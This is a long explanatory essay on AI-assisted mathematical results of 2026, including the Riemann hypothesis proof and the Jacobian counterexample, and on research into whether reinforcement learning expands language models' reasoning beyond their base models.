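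### Lamzouri's version

Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine, an expert on these zeros, gave up on Claude's paper after a couple of hours. He told Live Science (*'This is what happened with Claude and me'*) that there was something in it, but it was too complicated and "not human." He read the articles Claude had drawn on and found a simpler proof of his own.

Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, proves directly, without the matrix, that the number of simple zeros on the line is at least 2N minus a sum over pairs of zeros. This holds even if some terms of the sum are negative. In the basic version the sum is about 4N/3, so the bound is about 2N/3. The refined version gives 67.25%, as before.

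Maynard said that Lamzouri's argument "reframes everything in a conceptually clearer way" for people in the field. The argument also led to new results. Lamzouri proved that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both, a result that is not in Claude's paper. *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) has since raised the figure to more than 88.88%.

Lamzouri's proof shows that Claude's proof contained an idea that a person could extract and improve. As with GPT-5.4 Pro's proof in April, the complicated presentation had made the idea hard to see. Lamzouri says that Claude's work inspired his, so his proof isn't evidence that he would have found the result unaided.

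### A counterexample that anyone can check

Some AI results are just objects, without the argument that a proof gives people to study. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn each point (x, y, z) into another point. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map changes volumes near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map must reverse the first, so no two points can land in the same place.

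On 19 July 2026 Alpöge published a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes it out as

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student can check both facts by hand. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture remains open.

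Van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the formulas, except that he had used AI. Van den Essen set out to show how someone could have found a counterexample with elementary mathematics.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that Tao considered it very unlikely that anyone could have found the example by brute force. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients that can be chosen. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 of its coefficients must be zero. With so many more conditions than choices, one would not expect a solution unless the polynomials had some special structure. The model, or Alpöge working with it, presumably used such structure to narrow the search, but the finished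 example doesn't show what that structure was.

Four days later, David Speyer gave a geometric explanation using the tangent lines of a curve. Gao (2026) extended it to every dimension above two in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, with some help from Claude. So the idea that other people could use came from Speyer after the counterexample, and we don't know whether the AI had the same idea before he did.

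### Distance, patience and reuse

The unit distance proof draws on the most distant field, using deep algebraic number theory to answer a question about points in a plane. The formula in problem 1196 came from a neighbouring subject. Claude's zeta proof stayed almost entirely within its own subject, yet it is the one that Maynard said required a real new idea.

Since distance means less for a model than for a person, it's more informative to look at who had already tried each problem. Few of the people working on unit distances knew about towers of number fields, which the model did know about. Goldston and Suriajaya, by contrast, knew Montgomery's method thoroughly and had described the obstacle in print, and Lichtman had written a thesis on primitive sets. In these two cases the AI had less of a knowledge advantage, so its success is harder to explain by wide reading alone.

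Patience is another possible explanation, and it is easy to underestimate. Price needed only one prompt for problem 1196, but he had been giving Erdős problems to AI for months. OpenAI's model also produced its proof in one go, as part of a test on a collection of Erdős problems. Litt notes that the best autonomous results have come from trying entire lists of problems and solving some of them. A success from such a list is less impressive than the same success on a problem chosen in advance, and Wood warns that the public doesn't see the failures.

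The zeta result is the best documented of the three, and it needed both many attempts and an idea. It took dozens of parallel attempts for a copy of Claude to be looking at those eigenvalues. But more attempts at the assigned calculation would have achieved nothing, because it was the wrong one. The copy had to notice that the opposite count was informative, which it did within three and a half hours.

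People have already reused all three proofs. Alexeev and colleagues applied the weighted chains to several other conjectures about primitive sets and found a shorter proof of the theorem Lichtman proved in 2022. Others extended the method to polynomials and permutations. GPT-5.4 Pro proved one of the other conjectures about primitive sets, problem 1217, on its own. The weighted-chain method does not seem to work for problem 143, a version that allows non-whole numbers, because exact divisibility no longer applies.

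The unit distance proof influenced work on another problem within about a week. The sum-product conjecture implies, roughly, that a large set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) disproved it using number fields whose size grows with the set. Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, called the work mostly human and said that the ideas already existed but the right combination was hard to find. The unit distance proof by OpenAI's model can also fairly be described as a hard-to-find combination of existing ideas.

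Sawin found serious obstacles to using the same approach on two problems closer to the original: distinct distances in the plane and unit distances in three dimensions. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) did use number fields to make progress on another geometric question, but its authors credit the decisive new idea to GPT-5.6 Pro. As AI systems do more of the follow-up work, reuse will be weaker evidence of what human mathematicians find worth building on.

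## Did the great results of autumn 2026 contain new theory?

In August 2026 a post on Schneier on Security pointed out that nobody had yet seen an AI develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. The writers guessed that this would change soon. Many mathematicians already regarded some famous problems, above all the Riemann hypothesis, as a test of this ability. They believed these problems could be solved only with new mathematics, so a machine that solved one would first have to create some.

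In a March interview that Understanding AI quotes, Tao said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that such a problem needed either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two previously unconnected areas. Maynard, who had tightened a limit on the possible exceptions to the hypothesis in 2024, expected it to need "some big idea from somewhere else," according to kwnorton in *The Absurd Mathematician*.

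They had historical reasons for this view. Connes (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis*, surveyed 165 years of work on the problem, including whole theories developed in the hope of solving it. There was also a precedent in a simpler version of the hypothesis, which concerns curves over finite number systems, where arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock. André Weil proved this version in the 1940s, and rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry to do so. But in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof for many of the same curves, which showed that the theorem didn't need new theory in those cases.

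In mid-October Tao said on a podcast that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050 (Zador, *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*). thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasts on the site Metaculus put the date of a proof at 2035 a week before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on such questions, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. When somebody asked Claude about a 40-day window, it said 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

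All these forecasts were about timing. They would have been just as wrong whether or not AI had invented the new mathematics that Tao expected, so we have to look at the proofs to find out if it did.

### Navier–Stokes and the invariant subspace problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

Here ν is the fluid's viscosity, p is its pressure and f is any outside force. OpenAI's September proof, credit for which is disputed, shows that an initially smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time even if f is smooth.

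The force gives the prover a lot of freedom, because one can write down a flow that speeds up without limit and then define f as whatever force balances the equation. The hard part is choosing the flow so that f stays smooth right up to the moment the speed becomes infinite. Without an outside force, f is zero and this freedom disappears. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup for this harder version on 20 November, with a great deal of help from AI. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved it for the Euler equations, as Tao reported that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

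A construction like this can succeed without new theory, because it only has to produce one flow that blows up. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls the forced result technically impressive but thinks it teaches us little about real fluids. The flows are exceedingly complicated and, he suspects, so unstable that a small disturbance would destroy them. He would rather have a proof that flows stay smooth for all time outside some exceptional set of starting conditions, which he sees as a first step towards understanding turbulence. The unforced proof came after he wrote this, but it doesn't settle whether such a proof is possible, since the starting conditions that lead to blowup may all be exceptional.

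The invariant subspace problem also ended with a construction. It concerns operators, which turn vectors into vectors and respect addition and scaling. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every operator maps some line into itself, if complex numbers are allowed. In infinitely many dimensions, this can fail. For example, the operator that turns the sequence (a₁, a₂, a₃, …) into (0, a₁, a₂, …) maps no line into itself. But it does map the set of all sequences that begin with 0 into itself, which makes that set an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional setting, has an invariant subspace other than {0} and the whole space.

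On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that builds an operator on a Hilbert space with no non-trivial closed invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators of this kind on other infinite-dimensional spaces in the twentieth century, so a counterexample was already a real possibility. The paper is short enough for specialists to see soon whether the construction contains an idea they can use elsewhere, but as of 5 December they had had only three days to study it.

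### From quasi-Riemann to Riemann

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One manuscript contains a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Kontorovich said that a person who proved it would get "an instant Fields Medal" (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*).

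To see what that means, start with the zeta function, which Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) introduces as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Euler found that this equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so multiplying out the factors gives each term of the sum once. This is why the zeta function contains information about the primes. (The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is above 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to other values of s.)

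If you add log p for every power of a prime p up to X, the total is close to X. For X = 100, it is about 94. The error is at most roughly X^θ if no zero has a real part greater than θ. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero has real part 1/2, so that θ is 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that θ is some fixed number below 1. When X is a trillion, the error could be about 760 billion with an exponent of 0.99, but only about a million with an exponent of 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1, so they had no fixed exponent below 1.

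The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even the weaker statement proved in his lifetime. But people reading OpenAI's 199-page paper recognised many of the ideas. Keating said that it used things people "had toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together, which describes a very good recombination of existing ideas.

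Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, in a four-page letter on his website. He and Claude had also proved the generalised version, which covers a family of related functions. Keating considers the generalised version vastly more important.

### Stepanov's argument over the whole numbers

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's. Stepanov wanted an upper limit on the number of points a curve can have over a finite number system. He built a polynomial that is zero to a high order at every one of those points, meaning its first several derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting each one as many times as its order, so if every order is at least m, there are at most D/m points. The difficult part is making m large while keeping D small.

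Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it isn't obvious what should replace the order of a root. The natural candidate is divisibility. A nonzero whole number divisible by M must be at least M in size, so a number that is divisible by M but smaller than M in size must be zero. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who has broken the main argument into 15 steps, describes a similar tension at its centre. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that, on his reading, the proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but limited in size, and links the primes with elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions.

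The replacement for multiplicity is a chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift is an established way of turning one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another. Alpöge writes that each lift imitates multiplicity, and that Claude suggested using √X lifts for the sum over prime powers up to X. To count primes up to a million, you would chain a thousand lifts.

Alpöge says this is the one detail that will make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. It resembles the step in the unit distance disproof where OpenAI's model let the number field grow without limit. In both proofs, a known tool that people normally use at a fixed size grows with the problem. Alpöge adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" So the chain's length may have been the natural choice once someone had thought of the chain.

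The letter also describes who did what. Alpöge had been trying to combine two different ideas in a simplified setting, where one of them had already given a surprisingly easy proof of a celebrated theorem related to Riemann's. He guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then produced, by his count, tens of ideas that left him in awe, and "far outpaced" him near the end. It is less clear who decided to look at chains of theta lifts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the decision, but his letter says that ideas from the simplified setting "led us" to it.

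He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and warns that his description of them, which comes from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense." Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse," according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. If Alpöge's account is right, the comparison understates Claude's role, because Claude also proposed some of the directions to take. But the first strategic choice, to carry Stepanov's method over to the whole numbers by way of a simpler case, seems to have been at least partly human. Transcripts like those Anthropic published for its August result on the zeros would show who proposed what.

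### What the seventeen million lines contain

Two Lean organisations, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, confirmed the proof on 21 November. Buzzard, who took part in the checking, said mathematicians were in the ridiculous situation of knowing the proof was correct without knowing what it was. In 2024 he had called it ridiculous to suggest this problem as a test for AI.

Alpöge had released about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper, so the first expert opinions were tentative. (The 250,000-page written version reported in newspapers was a joke, and he apologised for the confusion, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.) Keating thought at first glance that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. This doesn't quite fit Alpöge's timeline, which begins with a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends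 with the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. Maynard thought it too early to say how much of the proof was conceptual theory building and how much was existing technique, and said it seemed to use "an awful lot of mathematics."

Much of that mathematics was background. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that people who mapped the code found the final argument needs only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools, many of them mature theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. A proof can therefore be longer than any human-written library and still contain little new theory, because the old theory has to be written in Lean first.

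The volunteers then tried to delete everything that the main theorem did not use, but this would have removed only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, instead unfolded the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications that the divisions between files had hidden, and folded it up again. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, they published a version with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. A few parts needed entirely new arguments, including one that let them drop the material related to Vandiver's conjecture, an old question in number theory.

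Some of the saving must come from tidier code and some from the new arguments, but a proof that shrinks this much probably had an organising idea from the start, even though it was very hard to see. If the original had worked through millions of separate cases, nobody could have removed 99.6% of it in five days without finding a new idea.

Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明* quotes the number theorist Abhishek Saha's estimate that mathematicians working together could get a readable version of the proof below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000. By the end of November there were two expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and no person has independently reviewed either in full. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein is writing his own account with help from three AI systems, and its second version ran to 265 pages and still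 lacked proofs of several intermediate results.

All the ingredients that people have identified so far have names in the existing literature. Elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions were familiar to number theorists long before Stepanov. The combination seems to be new, and so does the use of chains whose length grows with X. This fits the second half of what Tao said in March better than the first, because the proof appears to connect areas in a new way, but nobody has yet identified a new type of mathematics in it.

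### Masullo's draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on the generalised hypothesis for almost 12 years without using AI. He had planned to spend another year on it. In principle, the draft is ideal for comparison because it takes a human route to the same theorem and was written by someone who hadn't seen the machine's.

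In practice the proof isn't finished. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* explains that Masullo derives a formula linking the positions of the zeros with arithmetic data, and wants to use it to deduce where the zeros can be. On page 522 he left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about their location. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems to Vakil, who said he was taking no position on whether the strategy works. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, finds the proof credible and without major gaps. He also says its approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's.

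The draft does weaken the view that the AI proof's length is a sign that a machine wrote it. Masullo, working alone, also needed 940 pages, and he did not have to rebuild the background theory line by line. If the draft can be completed, specialists will be able to ask whether either proof introduces concepts that the other does not need. For example, if Masullo's proof needs a new theory and Claude's does not, the old belief about the Riemann hypothesis was wrong, as Stepanov's proof showed it was for curves.

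### Zador's map of five proofs

Two attempts to measure how AI proofs differ from human ones appeared in the autumn. In one, the neuroscientist Tony Zador used Claude to map five proofs that exist in Lean. AI had helped to find two of them, the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the forced Navier–Stokes result. The other three were human proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lennart Carleson's 1966 theorem on Fourier series, and a 2023 result in combinatorics by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao.

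Zador divided mathematics into 35 fields by clustering about 30,000 highly cited papers by title and topic. He then assigned every Lean file to a field using its name and the names of the results in it. From this he calculated two numbers for each proof. One is the effective number of fields, which is 1 if every step lies in one field and N if the steps are spread evenly over N fields. The other is the share of links between steps that cross fields, where a link means that one step uses another.

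The Riemann proof spanned the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links crossing between fields, 29%. Zador takes this as support for what he had heard from Tao and others, that AI proofs span more areas of mathematics than human ones.

He says that he is not a mathematician and that the whole map came from automatic analysis of text and code. He assigned the steps for Fermat and Navier–Stokes more roughly than the rest. Two AI proofs and three human ones are also a very small sample, and they prove different theorems. The Riemann hypothesis touches many fields regardless of who proves it. If most of the original code builds background tools, the count of fields will also partly reflect what Lean's library lacked.

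The map also can't detect new theory, because its 35 fields come from papers that people have already written and cited, and Zador's method assigns every step of a proof to one of those fields. If Claude had founded a new field, the method would have spread that work across the existing 35, and the proof would have looked unusually broad.

Zador compares the search for the proof to Deep Blue's search through chess moves. The proof's breadth doesn't establish that the search worked this way, because a map of the finished proof doesn't include the failed attempts. Alpöge's description of working from an analogy in a simpler setting suggests a much more selective search.

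### Proving Euclid again

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, avoided comparing different theorems by having AI models prove the same ones that a person had. They used all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, with Thomas Heath's English translation as the human version. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For every proposition, a fresh copy of the model received the statement, without Euclid's proof, and a list of what it could cite: the definitions, postulates, common notions (Euclid's general axioms) and earlier propositions.

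Li and colleagues measured the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of citations they share by the number that appear in either. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, they score 2/4, or 0.5. Proofs from separate runs of Opus scored 0.68 against one another on average, but only 0.37 against Heath's. About 40% of the Opus citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. They call this style "building from the ground up." Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

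Proposition 18 of Book V of Euclid's *Elements* is an example. In modern notation, if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. Euclid argues by contradiction and cites three earlier theorems. The AI proof goes back to the definition of proportion, under which a : b = c : d means that, for all whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is, respectively, greater than, equal to or less than nd. This allows a short, direct proof. When n is greater than m, comparing m(a + b) with nb amounts to comparing ma with (n − m)b, and the definition gives the same outcome for c and d. When n is not greater than m, m(a + b) is always greater than nb, and m(c + d) is always greater than nd.

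The direct proof is no less insightful than the other. Commentators have long complained that Euclid, in his own argument, assumed without saying so that a fourth quantity in the right proportion always exists, and the direct proof doesn't need that assumption. Going back to the foundations can show good taste rather than a failure to use theory.

The study has other limits. Much of the gap comes from differences in how much detail the proofs include, since the models had to list everything they used, while Euclid leaves many definitions implicit. Li and colleagues classify about 68% of the Opus proofs as following the same route as Heath's at a different level of detail, and about 27% as taking a different route. Fable took a different route for 7% of the propositions and GPT-6 Astra for 35%, so it is doubtful that there is one AI style. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Greek geometry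 may not be representative of modern mathematics, and that a single human text cannot show how much people vary.

The experiment also could not have revealed any theory building, because each copy of a model proved one proposition and stopped. A copy could not start a theory by stating a lemma for later copies to use or by proposing a better definition.

### The case that theory is still missing

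In September, twenty-five Fields medallists published an open letter about AI in mathematics. They warned against treating success at solving problems as an end in itself, and called it "only a tool and proxy" for reaching "conceptual understanding and insight." The letter came out before the quasi-Riemann and Riemann proofs, so the signatories didn't devise this standard to exclude them.

Klainerman, writing in October, gives the fullest version of the argument. He contrasts Abel's proof about fifth-degree equations, which mathematicians have essentially forgotten, with Galois's framework, which transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI has so far done work of Abel's kind. Established fields suit AI because people have already formulated the questions and developed the concepts. He asks what a machine would have to optimise to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. He adds that language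 models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced their ideas.

The point about Abel and Galois is good, but the other two are weaker. Nobody can write down what Galois was optimising either, and he too learned mathematics largely from finished texts. Being unable to say how a process could produce new concepts is little reason to think it can't. Klainerman and others have also proved the stability of black holes in well over two thousand pages, and he says he can think of no more important goal than a shorter, more conceptual proof. People often prove a theorem first and find the theory afterwards, so the lack of a theory in November 2026 would not set Claude apart from them.

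Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, made the opposite forecast in his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. He expects AI to be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young mathematicians. That may be a reason for Tsimerman to word it carefully, but it doesn't affect whether he is right.

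### Whether the criterion keeps moving

An obvious complaint is that sceptics keep raising the standard, so no result could ever prove them wrong. In 2024 David Silver said that AlphaProof had added nothing to mathematical knowledge. AI then proved new theorems, and by August 2026 the objection was that these were only counterexamples and applications of known techniques. Now AI has helped to prove the theorem that was supposed to need new mathematics, and people are asking whether the proof contains any.

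The complaint is fair to some people and not to others. Litt, the writers on Schneier on Security and the Fields medallists were all asking for new theory or conceptual understanding before the proofs of October and November. They don't have to change their criterion, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was only ever a proxy for it. The assumption that nobody could prove the hypothesis without building a theory has failed, or at least come into doubt.

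If the Riemann hypothesis needed new mathematics, then Alpöge and Claude must have created some. Anyone who denies that they did has to say that the hypothesis never needed it, which contradicts what most experts believed until 20 November. That denial may well be right, but the evidence for it must come from reading the proof. It would be a mistake to infer that a problem needed no new theory just because a machine solved it. Some people made this mistake with AlphaGo, when they decided that Go had never required intuition.

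In a post on 23 November, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*, Alpöge said he had forgotten to stress what he considers the main point. For curves over finite number systems, mathematicians have an object called H¹, and the zeros come out of it as eigenvalues. Nobody has found the corresponding object for ordinary number fields. He regards arguments like his and Claude's as raw material for working out how to define it. He has always thought the proof ought to be simple, and takes the many hard steps as a sign that the present framework is inadequate.

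So the person who knows the proof best thinks that it does not yet contain the theory it points to. His view should carry a lot of weight, though he concedes that he hasn't mastered Claude's part of the argument, which could contain a new concept that nobody has named. The method does seem to extend. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced a version for the zeta functions of two large classes of number fields. The code for this version assumes three results without proof, and somebody still has to check that they match the published theorems. An extension like this shows that the argument is more than a trick for one function. A definition of H¹ for number fields that made the proof short would be theory building by anyone's standard, whether a person or a machine supplied it.

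## What do controlled tests show about reasoning beyond the training data?

We can learn only a limited amount about an AI system from a famous proof, because outsiders seldom know what the system trained on or how often it failed, and nobody can rerun the discovery. In a controlled test, researchers know which problems the model trained on because they chose them. They test it on many problems and count the failures as well as the successes, so they can calculate a success rate. They can also repeat the test on another model, or on the same model before and after training. However, the problems are usually far easier than the ones mathematicians care about, and most of the models are small enough for a university to train.

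### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or reliability

RL rewards successes, so it may only make a model do reliably what it already did occasionally. To test this, researchers compare the trained model with its *base model*, the version from before RL, giving both many attempts at each problem.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

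pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 0.001 probability of solving a problem on each independent attempt, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of including a success. If reinforcement learning then raises the probability per attempt to 0.5, pass@1 (the chance of success in one attempt) rises 500-fold, while pass@1,000 (the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts) rises only from 63% to nearly 100%.

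*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) calls this kind of gain an efficiency improvement. It reserves "capability expansion" for problems that the RL-trained model can solve and the base model cannot solve at any sampling budget. This definition is clear but hard to apply. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, an ordinary language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with enough samples the base model would eventually produce any solution. Researchers therefore have to pick a budget, and their answer depends on which one they pick.

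Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their mathematics tests used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. As RL training continued, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

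RL training can make a model lose solutions because it shifts probability towards the approaches that succeed most often. An approach that works on only a few problems can then become too rare to turn up.

A model given many attempts also has many chances to guess a numerical answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on problems that the models rarely got right. In a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest questions it had answered. They also tested a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions instead of through RL. It beat the base model at every number of attempts, so the test can detect a wider range of ability when there is one.

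### The replies to Yue and colleagues

One reply was that the base models were getting credit for bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and reported that base models often reach the right answer through flawed steps. A small language model judged the reasoning, whereas Yue and colleagues judged it by hand but for few problems, so neither check is strong enough to rule out the other's result.

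Others thought the training had been too short. ProRL, short for prolonged RL, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and concluded that RL could take it beyond its base model. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, then compared the two models question by question, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each question. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Only nine of the 48 were in mathematics.

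The results for individual puzzle types are less one-sided than the totals. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL got 96% right at the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so the gain was in reliability, though it was enormous. On puzzles about counting legs, ProRL got 28% right at the first attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but after 1,024 attempts it had solved only 30%, compared with 40%. On a few other types of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. RL therefore extended what the model could do on some puzzles, but lost more on others.

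Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the losses to overtraining, an explanation more favourable to RL. Training often uses eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, p is probably near 1/8, so pass@256 is already nearly 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can still crowd out unusual approaches. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training for 20 passes through the problems instead of five raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

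They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. With no success to reward, the training could only make the failed attempts less likely, which left more probability for everything else. This suggests that RL can learn from problems where every attempt fails. The most common method can't, because it scores each attempt against the average of its group, and when all the attempts fail, they all score exactly the average.

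But the gains were small. With the full version of this method, pass@256 was at most 0.4 points above the base model's on three benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it was ten points higher, but that is only three of the contest's 30 problems. Chen and colleagues also found that some problems on which the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RL. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these.

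The largest reported gain came with help from a teacher model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they found the limit of what the model could solve, showed it the teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or just past that limit, and then applied RL. Twenty problems per round is very few, but the new approaches may have come from the teacher, with RL only reinforcing them.

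### Where the dispute stands

*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes RL on a model with a trillion parameters, far larger than the others. Pass@1,024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The paper concludes that RL first brings out dormant abilities and then makes them reliable, but cannot invent a technique that was missing from the original training data. This last claim is an inference from the measured levelling-off. Testing it would require removing a technique from the data, as in the imagined case of a model that had never seen a colouring argument, and checking whether RL could produce it.

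*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls RL's success "highly contingent" and says that RL mostly sharpens a model's choices where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of the base model's competence.

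The two sides now disagree less about the measurements than about how to describe them. Standard RL makes rare successes common but often loses some of the rarest. Better-chosen practice problems can prevent much of that loss and may add a few new successes. When training raises a solution's frequency from one in 100,000 attempts to one in two, whether the solution was "already there" depends partly on how many attempts one is willing to allow.

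These results also concern particular ways of training language models. AlphaZero started without any human games and became superhuman through RL, so RL can produce new ability. Outsiders generally can't run the same comparison on the systems behind the proofs of 2026, because they can't sample the base versions.

If an RL-trained model solved a whole class of problems that its base model missed after thousands of attempts, training would have substantially improved what the model can solve within that many attempts. We still couldn't call the improvement insight without reading the solutions, because a model that had only stopped making a mistake somewhere in every 50-step calculation would produce the same result.

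Greater reliability can also let a model find harder proofs. When a proof needs two ideas, though, this assumes that a model trained on each separately can combine them.

### Practising one method and needing another

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption directly in *OMEGA*. They wrote 40 templates, each of which generates problems of one type at a chosen difficulty, with answers that a program can compute. They then trained models on some types and tested them on others, in three ways based on Boden's kinds of creativity.

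In the *exploratory* tests, the model must apply a method it was trained on to a harder case. For example, it might be trained to count the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides and diagonals of an octagon, then tested on the same problem for a 12-sided figure.

The *compositional* tests require two methods that the model has practised separately. For example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. In the test, it must find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

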